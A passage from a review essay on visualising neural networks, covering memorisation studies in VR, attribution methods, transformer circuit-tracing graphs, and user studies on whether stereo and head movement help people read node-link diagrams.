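|---|---|---|---|
| CovidResNet, photographs | 78% | 1% | 42% |
| CovidResNet, CT scans | 96% | 49% | 97% |
| CovidDenseNet, CT scans | 97% | 50% | 99% |

Linse and colleagues then looked at the 512 feature maps of the last convolutional layer while the networks processed a sunflower image or a CT scan. After standard training, each map tended to be either on or off, and the active maps were active over broad areas. After training with shuffled labels, nearly all the maps showed some activity, scattered over many small spots. The networks trained on noisy copies also had fine-grained maps, in which neighbouring values often differed sharply.

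Feature visualisation showed a similar contrast. In CovidResNet with standard training on photographs, early filters responded mainly to edges and later ones to textures and shapes. The image generated for "crocodile head" contained large scales and eyes, and the one for the cartoon dog Snoopy contained his snout and black nose. After the other two kinds of training, the images were mostly high-frequency patterns, which change abruptly from one pixel to the next. Linse and colleagues conclude that networks memorise images through such patterns and particular local arrangements of pixels. In the abstract, they go further and say that high-frequency features lead to poor performance on new images.

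The accuracy figures don't support that stronger claim, and the high-frequency patterns are at most a sign of memorisation. On CT scans, the networks trained on noisy copies also produced these patterns, yet they scored as well as those with standard training or slightly better. Linse and colleagues acknowledge that memorised and useful patterns can coexist in one network, and they found no feature map that handled only one kind.

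Even that is uncertain, because the three kinds of training differed in several ways. Only the standard one used random variations of the images and a penalty on large weights. Adding noise to training images discourages a network from relying on fine detail, so the smoother pictures may come from the added noise rather than from correct labels. For the noisy copies, the result partly follows from the experiment's design, since the noise was often the only difference between two copies with different labels. Linse and colleagues also warn that feature visualisation may itself be biased towards high-frequency patterns.

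The high scores on CT scans may also have simpler causes. With only two classes, a label chosen at random is correct half the time, so the noisy copies misled the network much less than they did with 101 classes. The dataset also has about 20 scans per person, and Linse and colleagues don't say whether they kept each person's scans together when they set aside the test images. If they didn't, the network could have scored higher because it had already been trained on scans of the same lungs.

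The three-dimensional scene contributed little to the finding, which came from feature maps and generated images. These are flat pictures that can be printed in a journal, and the argument didn't depend on the positions of the panels or the lines on the floor. Linse and colleagues advise readers to zoom in on the images because the crucial patterns are too fine to see otherwise. Headsets show fine detail poorly, and the researchers added a magnifier to DeepVisionVR because the resolution for each eye is limited. The software also has a desktop mode, and they don't say which mode they used for the analysis. The scene may have made it convenient to browse the layers, but the case study supports feature visualisation, with the reservations above, rather than immersion.

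### Changing the input inside the scene

A more direct test would have been to remove the fine detail from test images and measure how far each network's accuracy fell. *Immersive Neural Network Exploration* (2023), a poster, describes an updated DeepVisionVR that comes closer to allowing this. Users can adjust an image's pixels within the virtual scene and see how the network's output changes.

The update also adds three established methods for scoring the influence of each pixel. One is input masking. Another, Integrated Gradients, compares the image x with a neutral starting image b, often a completely black one. For pixel i and a network output F, the score is

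(x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the black image gradually turns into the photograph. At each stage, the method measures how much a slight change in pixel i would affect the output. It averages these measurements and multiplies the result by the pixel's total change. Measuring only at the finished photograph could miss an important pixel, because the output may have levelled off by then. The scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the two images, but they depend on the starting image b. If b is black, any black pixel in the photograph scores zero, even if its darkness matters. The remaining method, GradientShap, reduces this problem by averaging over several starting images and random points along the way.

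The last addition produces adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong. It uses the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

Here L is the network's error, and ε is a small number. Every pixel moves by ε in whichever direction increases the error, so the effects of these tiny changes add up. For one neuron with 1,000 inputs and weights averaging 0.1 in size, shifting each input by 0.01 in the worst direction changes the weighted sum by 1.

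Linse and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples might exploit the part of a network that memorises fine patterns. With these additions, a user could compare how easily the standard and memorising networks fail. This would still test only whole networks, because all of these tools change or score the input. To find out whether a particular feature map matters, a user would need to switch it off.

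Maynooth University's *NeuralVizVR* combines several of these functions in an open-source platform that runs in a headset, on a desktop or in a web browser. Users can build and modify networks, see their layers and activations, and test them against various attacks. A language-model assistant offers explanations and guidance as they work. Novices may well find this helpful, but the assistant's explanations of a network need checking as much as the visualizations do.

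### ANNtoNIA and data presence

Most of these projects had to connect a machine-learning library, which doesn't draw virtual worlds, to a game engine, which isn't designed for training networks. In AIive, VR-ANN and DeepVisionVR, a Python program runs the network and sends the results to Unity, while Caffe2Unity loads the machine-learning library into Unity itself. Each team wrote its own connection to suit its choice of library and style of drawing.

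Bellgardt's 2025 dissertation ends with ANNtoNIA, a framework meant to make such tools easier to develop. He describes its design in detail and outlines possible applications. Easier development would help researchers as well as programmers. Comparing VR-ANN with DeepVisionVR now would not separate the effects of layout, controls and type of network. If one framework could produce versions of a view that differed in a single respect, researchers could find out which differences matter.

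Bellgardt works with mechanical engineers, who could use machine learning to study manufacturing but often don't trust models they can't see into. He also argues that without some intuition for how a model works, they can't use it to make discoveries about the manufacturing process. His dissertation therefore presents immersive applications for several stages of the work, including labelling data, exploring it and viewing the trained model. He reports that evaluations of each application suggested that it helped users.

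Data presence, Bellgardt's term for a sense that abstract data are real, links these applications. An engineer who felt it might examine a network much as they would a machine, by walking around it and looking closely at whatever seems odd. Linse and colleagues expect the same of DeepVisionVR, where they say the network appears as a physical machine that users can touch.

A sense of presence could plausibly explain why people might explore a network for longer or remember it better. But AIive's swinging spheres and VR-ANN's square grids are their designers' inventions, unlike the shape of a physical machine, which is part of how it works. Either display could still feel real to someone standing inside it, and a strong sense of presence might make people more confident in a misleading picture. To test this, an experimenter could show people the same network with and without a headset, ask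 how real it seemed, and then have them predict its output for new inputs.

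## How do experts use node-link diagrams on ordinary screens?

A fair test of an immersive tool would compare it with the flat diagrams that experts already use. Few of these diagrams show every neuron. Their designers have mostly worked on choosing what to leave out and defining what the remaining lines mean. Over the years, the lines have gone from representing data passing between operations to representing the estimated effect of one feature on another.

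### Links as data flow

The TensorFlow Graph Visualizer, which Wongsuphasawat, Smilkov and colleagues described in 2018, draws the dataflow graph of a model written in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. A thicker link carries a larger array of numbers from one operation to the next. Developers can use the picture to check that their code builds the network they intended. The picture doesn't show weights or activations, so it can't help them find out why a trained model made a mistake.

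A raw dataflow graph is hard to read because even a small model has many operations, some of which exist only for training. The visualizer simplifies the graph by grouping operations by the names programmers give them. These names look like file paths, so it puts "conv1/weights" and "conv1/biases" into one box called "conv1", which the user can open. It also merges links between the same two boxes.

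A few operations still connect to nearly everything, such as the one that sets the starting values of all the weights. The visualizer moves these high-degree nodes to an area beside the main graph and replaces their lines with small icons next to the nodes they connect to. The main graph then mostly shows the path of the data from input to output. Because the rule only counts links, it can also remove an operation that matters to the design, which the user then has to put back by hand. The quality of the grouping also depends on how well the programmer named the operations.

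### Links as summarised influence

CNNVis, which Mengchen Liu and colleagues published in 2017, was an early attempt to show experts what a large convolutional network had learned. It groups neurons in a layer if they respond similarly to the image classes, and fills each group's box with the image patches that activate its neurons most strongly. When several groups in one layer connect to the same groups in the next, it draws their links as one bundle. This makes the bundles more meaningful than ones that only collect lines running close together on the screen, but they still hide the individual connections.

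Summit (Hohman, Park, Robinson and Chau, 2020) shows which feature maps an image classifier relies on for a whole class of images, and which earlier feature maps drive them. For each image in the class, it estimates the influence of one feature map on another by applying the part of the filter that connects them and taking the highest value in the resulting grid. It then counts how often each connection is among the strongest. Finally, it uses PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages, to pick out the best-connected feature maps, and draws those.

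Summit's diagram for the tench, a fish that anglers like to be photographed with, included feature maps that respond to hands and people. This is a useful warning about the training photographs that a developer would be unlikely to get by looking at individual weights. The diagram doesn't show how much the hands matter to the answer, because Summit counts how often a strong signal passed along a link but doesn't test the effect of removing that signal. Hohman and his co-authors called these class diagrams "attribution graphs", but researchers now mostly use that term for the diagrams of language models described below, which are built differently and cover one prompt at a time.

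### A flow diagram of a language model

Most newer tools are for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, for each token. Every layer adds to these vectors. Its attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and its feed-forward part, which contains ordinary neurons, processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns a token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

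*InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser tool that shows this process in two ways. The first view is a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Each cell shows the token that the vector at that point most resembles, so the user can see roughly when the model settles on its next word. The second is a Sankey diagram, a node-link diagram in which the width of a band shows the size of a flow. Its nodes are the attention parts, the feed-forward parts and the points where the model adds their outputs to the vector.

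The program calculates the flows from the top down. It divides the flow at each addition according to the lengths of the vectors that were added. For an attention part that adds δ to the incoming vector x, the share is

share = ‖δ‖ / (‖δ‖ + ‖x‖)

If δ has length 2 and x has length 8, attention gets 20% of the flow. This share depends only on the vectors' lengths. If δ points the opposite way to x, it cancels a quarter of x and leaves a vector of length 6, but the band still shows attention supplying 20%. A long vector can also point in a direction that makes no difference to the next token. The bands therefore show how much each part wrote, which is only a rough guide to its effect on the answer.

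Brunello and colleagues demonstrate the tool on Mistral 7B, a small open model, which they asked to reverse the number 13843234. The model swapped two digits, writing 43234381 instead of 43234831. In the grid, they found that the feed-forward part of layer 29, the fourth from last, had produced an 8 where the model went on to write a 3. In the Sankey diagram, that part had 1.7% of the flow, while the layer's other parts had at least 1.8%. They suggest that the model computed the right digit but failed to carry it through to the output.

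The user can test such an idea by editing a vector. The program measures how much of the vector h lies in the direction of one token, e_old, and moves that amount to the direction of another, e_new:

h' = h + (h · e_old)(e_new − e_old)

When Brunello and colleagues replaced the 3 with an 8, the model wrote 432348313, which has the eight digits in the right order followed by an unwanted 3. They think the extra digit came from inserting a vector that the network hadn't produced itself.

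The edit is a weak test of the diagnosis because inserting an 8 near the end of the calculation would probably make the model write an 8 regardless of what caused the mistake. Strengthening layer 29's own output would have been a better test. The difference between 1.7% and 1.8% is also too small to be strong evidence.

### How an attribution graph is built

An attribution graph goes further by splitting the feed-forward calculation into features. Its nodes are features rather than neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the version that most later work follows. They developed it at Anthropic on an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

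They begin by training a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the feed-forward parts of the model. If x_ℓ is the vector entering layer ℓ, the transcoder computes feature activations a_ℓ and uses them to reconstruct the feed-forward output y_ℓ:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ D_kℓ a_k, summed over all layers k up to ℓ

E and D are tables of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. A feature reads from one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones, so one feature can perform a computation that the original model repeats in several layers. The transcoder is trained to reconstruct the outputs accurately while using few features at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its reconstruction error was 21.7%.

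A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of the original model's feed-forward parts. The research model's best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used moderately hard prompts, which the original answered correctly but with no more than 80% confidence.

Explaining the replacement model would be of little use if its output differed from the original's. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the transcoder's errors back in as constants. They also reuse the original run's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and its factors for rescaling the vectors. The replacement then reproduces the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt. This match is built in, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

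The graph for the prompt has four kinds of node: the input tokens, the active features, the errors, and the likeliest output tokens. The link from feature s to feature t has the value

A_st = a_s w_st

where a_s is the activation of s, and w_st is how much t's input rises for each unit of that activation. This has the same form as a contribution in an ordinary network. Unlike an ordinary weight, though, w_st can change from prompt to prompt, because it includes every route from s to t through the fixed attention patterns.

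With everything else fixed, the links into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a feature receives 2.0 from one feature, 1.2 from another and −0.2 from an error node. Its input is 3.0, and if that exceeds its threshold, its activation is also 3.0. A reader can therefore account for the whole activation from the incoming links, although some of it may come from an error node that nobody can interpret.

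### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. To decide which nodes to keep, the program estimates how much each one influences the output along all routes. It ignores the signs of the links, scales the links into each node so that they add up to 1, and puts them in a matrix A. The influence along routes of every length is then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

For example, suppose the output receives 0.6 of its input from X and 0.4 from Y, while Z supplies half of X's input and a quarter of Y's. Z has no direct link to the output, but its influence is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4. A threshold on direct links would have missed Z. Because this method ignores signs, two routes that cancel each other both count as influential.

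By default, the program keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the links responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 links. Ameisen and colleagues show how other settings affect the graph for a prompt in which the model completes the acronym of the invented "International Advanced Security Group". Completeness here measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from errors and deleted nodes.

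| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Most graphs are bigger than this one, often with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links after pruning. Researchers explore them in an interactive display, with tokens running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Both axes already have a meaning, so there is no obvious use for a third. Clicking a node shows examples of text that activate the feature and the output tokens it promotes. Much of the work is reading, so a headset version would need to make a lot of small text legible.

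The researchers then label the features and combine similar ones into groups called supernodes. In another acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers grouped them because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym and all three had positive links to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic methods of grouping but found none good enough. The boxes and arrows in their published figures therefore depend partly on judgement.

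### An example: from Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or directly through a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

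Their graph contained a group of "Dallas" features with positive links to a group of "Texas" features. Another group, for the word "capital", led to "say a capital" features, which push the model towards naming some capital city. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both led to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model performs the two steps and also uses a shortcut.

After settling on the groups, they intervened in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model output other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it output answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento".

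The swap is the most convincing of these results because the graph predicted one particular answer out of all those the model could have given, whereas suppressing features could disrupt an answer for many reasons. Some swaps worked only when the researchers activated the new features more strongly, especially if those features represented something other than a US state.

### How well the checks work

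Interventions can look like stronger evidence than they are. Suppose the graph links A to B, B to C and C to the output. Ameisen and colleagues point out that suppressing A is almost certain to weaken B, since the experiment uses the same fixed attention patterns and linear effects as the graph. Changes in C and the output are the real test. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues trust changes to the model's answers most.

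The researchers also had some freedom in how they intervened, which makes a confirmation more likely. They often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values to change an answer, because setting them to zero wasn't enough. They also typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect.

Ameisen and colleagues ran a broader test that avoids picking out favourable cases. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph in turn and measured the change in later features. The rank correlation between the influence estimated from the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two orderings agreed perfectly. That is high enough to make the graph a useful source of hypotheses. But when they compared how disturbances spread through the replacement model and the original model, the results were reasonably similar one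 layer later and differed more with each layer after that, so a long chain of arrows is less trustworthy than a short one.

Their study of addition shows the strengths and limits of the explanations. For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph had one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column while keeping the sum's approximate size. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers.

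### How often the method works, and what it misses

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own rough judgement, which no one independently checked, and they knew the method best. They say their published examples are success cases, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

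Error nodes are one reason for failure. They feed into other nodes but have no incoming links, so a reader can't trace a route back past them. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model that refused a malware request written with scrambled letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't find out what had triggered the refusal.

Holding the attention patterns fixed also means that the graph shows what information attention moved from one token to another, but not why. In a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options. It didn't show the step of interest, which was how the model had picked out 1945 as the right year. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, have since developed a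 way to explain attention patterns through pairs of features and add the results to the graph.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, and sometimes a feature matters because something has switched it off. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are suppressed when a question is about a familiar person. A researcher has to compare two prompts to see them, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

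### What experts use now

In May 2025, Anthropic released an open-source library for making these graphs, with a display hosted by the interpretability website Neuronpedia (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). By August, users could also intervene on features in the display (Lin, *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!*, 2025). Neuronpedia has added graphs that trace attention and a viewer for an OpenAI language model with unusually few connections (Neuronpedia, 2026).

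Other groups have tested and extended the method. Goodfire, an interpretability company, applied it to a mechanism that researchers had already worked out in GPT-2, an older model. The method recovered interesting structure, but there were hints that the transcoder might break the computation down differently from the original. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that takes both images and text, and still relies on human experts to derive the final diagram. Image generators are harder, and in *DifFRACT* (2026) one graph explains only a single feature at one position and one step of image generation, not the whole image.

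Newer transcoders have improved the graphs only gradually. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a completeness of 0.902 on 100 prompts, against 0.894 for a simpler design with the same number of active features. Its advantage was larger on a stricter score that rewards complete routes from input to output (0.617 against 0.577).

Some tools help researchers compare diagrams, which is useful because a single diagram may depend on arbitrary choices. *CircuitKIT* (2026) can show two diagrams made with different methods or random starting points side by side, along with how far they agree. Colour shows a component's type, node size shows its estimated importance, and link opacity shows the link's score. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) changes a fact stored in the model and identifies the nodes whose role in the graph changes, so researchers have fewer nodes to label.

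### Reading the graphs

Labelling is still the slow part. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) cites an estimate of one to two hours of a researcher's time per graph. Labels are also easy to get wrong. Ameisen and colleagues made numerous mistakes even when labelling addition features, which they could later check against every possible sum. For instance, they thought one feature meant "the answer ends in 5", when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

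One cause may be that people usually label a feature from short passages of text around the point where it is most active. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *ADAG* that the preceding eight tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation only in the first three layers of the open model Llama 3.1 8B. Their system groups neurons by which input tokens affect them and which outputs they promote, and a language model then describes each group. On prompts like the Dallas one, they scored descriptions by how well another model could use them to predict the neurons' behaviour. For inputs, the average correlation was 0.78 with human descriptions and 0.77 with automatic ones. For effects on the output, the automatic descriptions did better, at 0.81 against 0.65.

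Patel and colleagues use a simpler method, in which a language model describes each feature and then sorts the descriptions into groups. This costs between 5 and 60 cents a graph. They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a group's description and had to pick out the one feature in ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 67% of the time for human groups and 81% for automatic groups of similar size. This test is biased towards the automatic method, which used the same kind of description to form its groups. In a test that used passages of text instead, both kinds of group scored 82%.

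The automatic method also found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. It did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to show the known structure. Patel and colleagues then ran it on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia and had another language model choose the ten most interesting graphs. They reviewed these themselves and thought two were worth presenting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model completed the name of a river, although the passage hadn't mentioned water.

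Neither study observed researchers at work, so they are better evidence about the quality of labels than about what a person learns from a graph. Researchers have also used language models to edit some diagrams before publication. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) used Claude to help cut the traced graphs down to the most prominent paths, and its supplementary material includes interactive versions so that readers can check what was left out.

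## Do stereo vision and head movement help people read node-link diagrams?

The case for viewing a neural network through a headset depends partly on the claim that people can follow links more accurately when they see them in depth. Researchers have tested this claim since the 1990s, mostly on abstract graphs for which they know the right answers. These experiments measure only whether people read a drawing correctly.

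### Tracing paths with depth cues

In *Evaluating Stereo and Motion Cues for Visualizing Information Nets in Three Dimensions* (1996), Ware and Franck measured how much larger a graph people could read with depth cues than without them. They used a monitor with stereo glasses and head tracking. On each trial, two nodes were red, and the participant had to decide whether a path of two links joined them. Half the trials had such a path, so guessing would give an error rate of about 50%. The graphs had four links for every three nodes, with the nodes in random positions, and participants could take as long as they liked.

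The first experiment compared a flat view with stereo plus head tracking. Its 11 participants made so few errors with the depth cues, even at 132 nodes, that Ware and Franck needed larger graphs to find the limit. They ran the test again with 11 participants and four displays, each with its own range of sizes. Errors rose roughly in proportion to the size of the graph:

error rate in % = C × number of nodes

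This formula accounted for 95% of the variance, with a different C for each display. The ratio between two displays' values of C shows how much larger a graph people could read with one than with the other at the same error rate.

| Display | Nodes in the graphs | C | Nodes at 20% error | Size relative to flat view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 21–105 | 0.369 | 54 | 1 |
| Stereo only | 51–171 | 0.232 | 86 | 1.6 |
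| Head tracking only | 81–225 | 0.167 | 120 | 2.2 |
| Stereo and head tracking | 111–291 | 0.123 | 163 | 3.0 |

Response times depended more on the number of nodes than on the display. They rose to about 13 seconds at around 100 nodes and then levelled off. They levelled off lower for the flat view, presumably because it became too jumbled to read with fewer nodes.

A further experiment, also with 11 participants, compared nine displays of graphs with 75 nodes and 100 links. The error rate was 26% for the flat view and 15.4% for stereo alone. A still perspective picture was not significantly better than the flat view. Other displays added motion through head tracking, automatic rotation or turning the graph with a mouse. Their error rate averaged 11.4% without stereo and 7.5% with it, and the type of motion made little difference. Answers took about 10 to 12 seconds, and people were slower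 when they controlled the motion themselves.

An ordinary computer can provide much of this benefit by letting people turn a 3D graph with a mouse. Comparing a headset with a motionless flat picture therefore overstates the headset's advantage over an ordinary computer. Joos and colleagues describe a later augmented-reality study by Belcher and others in which turning the graph by hand also helped people analyse links, while stereo alone was no better than a desktop display.

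Ware and Mitchell (2008), in *Visualizing Graphs in Three Dimensions*, found a much larger benefit on a stereo display of very high resolution. Participants had to say whether the shortest path between two nodes had two links or three. With stereo and motion, unskilled viewers made errors on fewer than 10% of trials at 333 nodes, and skilled viewers managed graphs of up to 1,000 nodes. Joos and colleagues report that people could read graphs of 33 nodes equally well in 2D, so the gain for unskilled viewers was about tenfold. According to McGuffin, Servera and Forest (2022), in *Path Tracing in 2D, 3D, and Physicalized Networks*, participants had only five seconds to look and couldn't control the view, which rotated by itself at 10° per second in the motion conditions.

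Ware and Mitchell point out that earlier displays showed far less detail than the eye can resolve. This may explain why they found a much larger gain in 2008 than the threefold gain found in 1996. It is also a reason to be cautious about headsets, which spread their pixels over a much wider field of view than the roughly 26° by 16° of the 2008 display.

### Was the flat picture a fair opponent?

In the 1996 experiments, the flat view was a random 3D arrangement with the depth removed. A layout designed for two dimensions would have had fewer crossings. Ware and Franck acknowledge that some of their flat pictures were impossible to read because overlapping lines hid where a link ended. They suggest that moving the nodes about at random in a flat picture might have worked as well as depth.

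McGuffin and colleagues tried to make the flat view more competitive. Their 34 participants, twice as many as in the 2008 experiment, looked for the shortest path between two nodes in networks of 70 nodes and 140 links. This path was always one to five links long. In the flat version, the program bent the links to reduce overlaps. In half the conditions, pointing at a node with a mouse highlighted its links. The researchers registered their predictions in advance, and people did make fewer errors in 3D.

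This answers only part of the objection, because the program still got the flat positions by projecting the 3D layout onto a plane and moving nodes apart where their labels overlapped. The flat view therefore again started from a layout meant for three dimensions. McGuffin and colleagues also note that shortest paths tend to be straighter in 3D, which could make them easier to find regardless of stereo or motion. Both versions appeared in the same headset, where people could move the network by hand, so the result favours 3D layouts over flat ones but doesn't compare a headset with a monitor.

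*A Study of Mental Maps in Immersive Network Visualization* (Kotlarek, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) compared a 30-inch monitor and mouse with a headset and hand-held controllers, using a separate layout computed for each display. Twenty people used both. They worked with three networks: 77 characters from *Les Misérables* with 254 links, 379 scientists with 914 links, and a power grid with 4,941 nodes and 6,594 links. In the path task, they selected the nodes on a shortest path. In the memory task, they studied five highlighted nodes for 30 seconds and tried to find them again after a 10-second blank. In the change task, they tried to spot five nodes that had been missing from an earlier view.

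| Task | Accuracy, monitor | Accuracy, headset | Time, monitor | Time, headset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 0.806 | 0.950 | 49 s | 68 s |
| Memory | 0.951 | 0.923 | 32 s | 51 s |
| Change | 0.804 | 0.756 | 59 s | 72 s |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in accuracy on the change task. The paper's introduction says that people recalled changes more accurately on the monitor, but the results don't support that.

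For the path task, accuracy was the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the chosen one, or zero if the chosen nodes didn't form a path. The headset's advantage came almost entirely from the power grid, where the average score was 0.893 with the headset and 0.500 with the other display. On the other two networks, the averages work out to about 0.98 and 0.96, so there was little room for improvement. The memory scores are harder to interpret because a wrong node earned partial credit for being close to a right one. Participants found only 63% of the target nodes exactly, yet their average score was 0.937, so the small gap between the displays may understate the difference in what people remembered.

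### Reading weights as well as links

A path task only requires people to see whether a link exists. In *Visual Comparison of Networks in VR* (2022), Joos, Jaeger-Honz and colleagues tested tasks that also required reading numbers. Their experiment in Konstanz combined two networks with the same 40 nodes into one picture, so each link had two weights between 0 and 1. The link's thickness showed the larger weight, its colour showed which network that weight came from, and a small cylinder in the middle filled in proportion to the difference between the two weights. The alternative was a matrix, a grid with a row and a column for every node and the two weights shown as shades of grey in each cell.

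Eighteen students and staff compared two networks in a headset, using both a node-link diagram and a matrix. They judged which network had the higher weight on more links, found the link with the largest difference in weight, estimated the difference at one link, and decided which network had more total weight at one node. When 8% of the possible links were present, they got 86% right with the node-link diagram and 64% with the matrix, taking 13.9 and 18.2 seconds on average. When 16% were present, they got 82% and 74% right, and the times no longer differed significantly. They rated the node-link diagram as less mentally demanding but more physically demanding, since they had to turn it and move around it.

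The researchers contrast this with a flat-screen study by Alper and others, in which the matrix beat the node-link diagram on every task. They argue that the immersive setting helped reverse the result. But they didn't test a flat condition, and they also changed the link design. In their pilot study, five people tried several designs in the headset. The cylinder design scored 80% at the lower density and 71% at the higher one. A design with two parallel tubes for each link, based on Alper's flat diagrams, scored only 60% and 40%. The new link design may explain much of the reversal, though five people are too few to be sure.

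### The pattern across 59 papers

The survey by Joos and colleagues covers 59 papers with user studies, 53 of which report controlled experiments. The median number of participants was 18, and the median graph had 120 nodes. Most comparisons favoured the immersive display, especially for tracing paths and for finding groups of closely connected nodes in complex graphs. People were often faster, and sometimes more accurate, with flat displays when the graph was simple or the task was to navigate quickly. Greffard and colleagues, for example, found that stereo revealed groups better than a flat view only when the graphs were complex.

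There is little evidence on tasks other than those best suited to depth. Forty-eight of the papers tested people on structure, such as paths and neighbours, while six tested memory and five tested whether people could detect changes.

Twenty-three of the 59 studies used both flat and 3D layouts. The number that used an ordinary monitor as the baseline is harder to determine, because some, like the one by McGuffin and colleagues, showed the flat layout in a headset too. Most of the studies that compared layouts also changed the display, so their results can't separate the effect of an extra dimension from that of the equipment.

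The survey includes a study relevant to tools for specialists, in which Abdelfattah and others compared flat and augmented-reality views of software systems. Augmented reality helped novices identify dependencies in large systems but did not help experienced developers, who may already have other ways to find what they need.

### Slower work, hidden nodes and discomfort

People were slower with the headset in all three of Kotlarek and colleagues' tasks. The researchers attribute this partly to unfamiliar controls and partly to people having fun with the view before moving on. They had also disabled rotation after it disoriented people in a pilot study, so participants had to walk around the network. Better controls might therefore reduce the difference in speed. People may also have been more accurate in the headset because they spent longer on each path, but extra time can't explain the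 2008 result, where everyone had the same five seconds.

Links in a 3D drawing rarely touch, but from any one viewpoint many appear to cross, and near nodes hide far ones. Zhang, Gröne and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Crossing Perception in 3D Graph Visualisation*, designed a virtual-reality experiment to find out when these apparent crossings matter. They varied the number of crossings, the angle at which the links seem to cross, and the gap in depth between them. Participants looked for shortest paths, counted shared neighbours and memorised paths. To keep the crossings constant, the program faded the graph out if a participant's head moved too far. The experiment therefore removed most of the head movement that normally separates overlapping links. It also had no flat condition, so it is more useful for designing 3D layouts than for deciding whether to use a headset.

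Several of Ware and Franck's participants found the head-tracked stereo view "somewhat stressful". Ware and Franck blamed the difficulty of the task and the jitter and brief freezes in the equipment, which they expected to improve. None of Kotlarek's participants had trouble with their more modern headset. In the Konstanz pilot, which took about an hour and a half, one of the five participants reported a headache and one motion sickness. Joos, Jaeger-Honz and colleagues shortened the main experiment to an hour and added eight breaks, and only one of the 18 participants mentioned dizziness. Short sessions with breaks seem tolerable, but an expert might want to study a model for a whole afternoon.

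Novelty is harder to rule out. Seventeen of Kotlarek's 20 participants preferred the headset, and although 16 had used virtual reality before, only two had used it extensively. People can enjoy a display that makes them perform worse. Joos and colleagues cite a study by Li and Wang in which people were slower and less accurate with a mobile augmented-reality view than with a flat one, but found it more exciting and motivating. Kotlarek's participants correctly felt that paths were easier to find in the headset, but they rated the memory task as equally difficult on both displays even though they did worse on it in the headset.

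Novelty probably doesn't fully explain the benefit for path tracing, however. Excitement alone wouldn't explain why errors fell so steeply with depth cues. A novelty effect should also shrink with practice, but in Ware and Mitchell's experiment, skilled viewers could read graphs about three times as large as unskilled viewers could.

### Does the benefit carry over to neural networks?

These experiments used abstract graphs or networks of people, power lines and software. Joos and colleagues found four immersive applications that display neural networks but listed no user study in that category, and the few evaluations that exist elsewhere tested other things. The argument that depth helps people read a neural network therefore relies on an analogy with these other kinds of graph, and the analogy fails in several ways.

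Path tracing is almost pointless in a fully connected network. Ware and Franck asked whether a path of two links joined two nodes. In Rogawski's digit classifier, the answer is always yes for a pixel and an output, because 128 such paths join them, one through each neuron in the middle layer. A user needs to know which paths carry a large signal and whether it is positive or negative. Stereo vision can help a user tell two lines apart, but it doesn't show which matters more.

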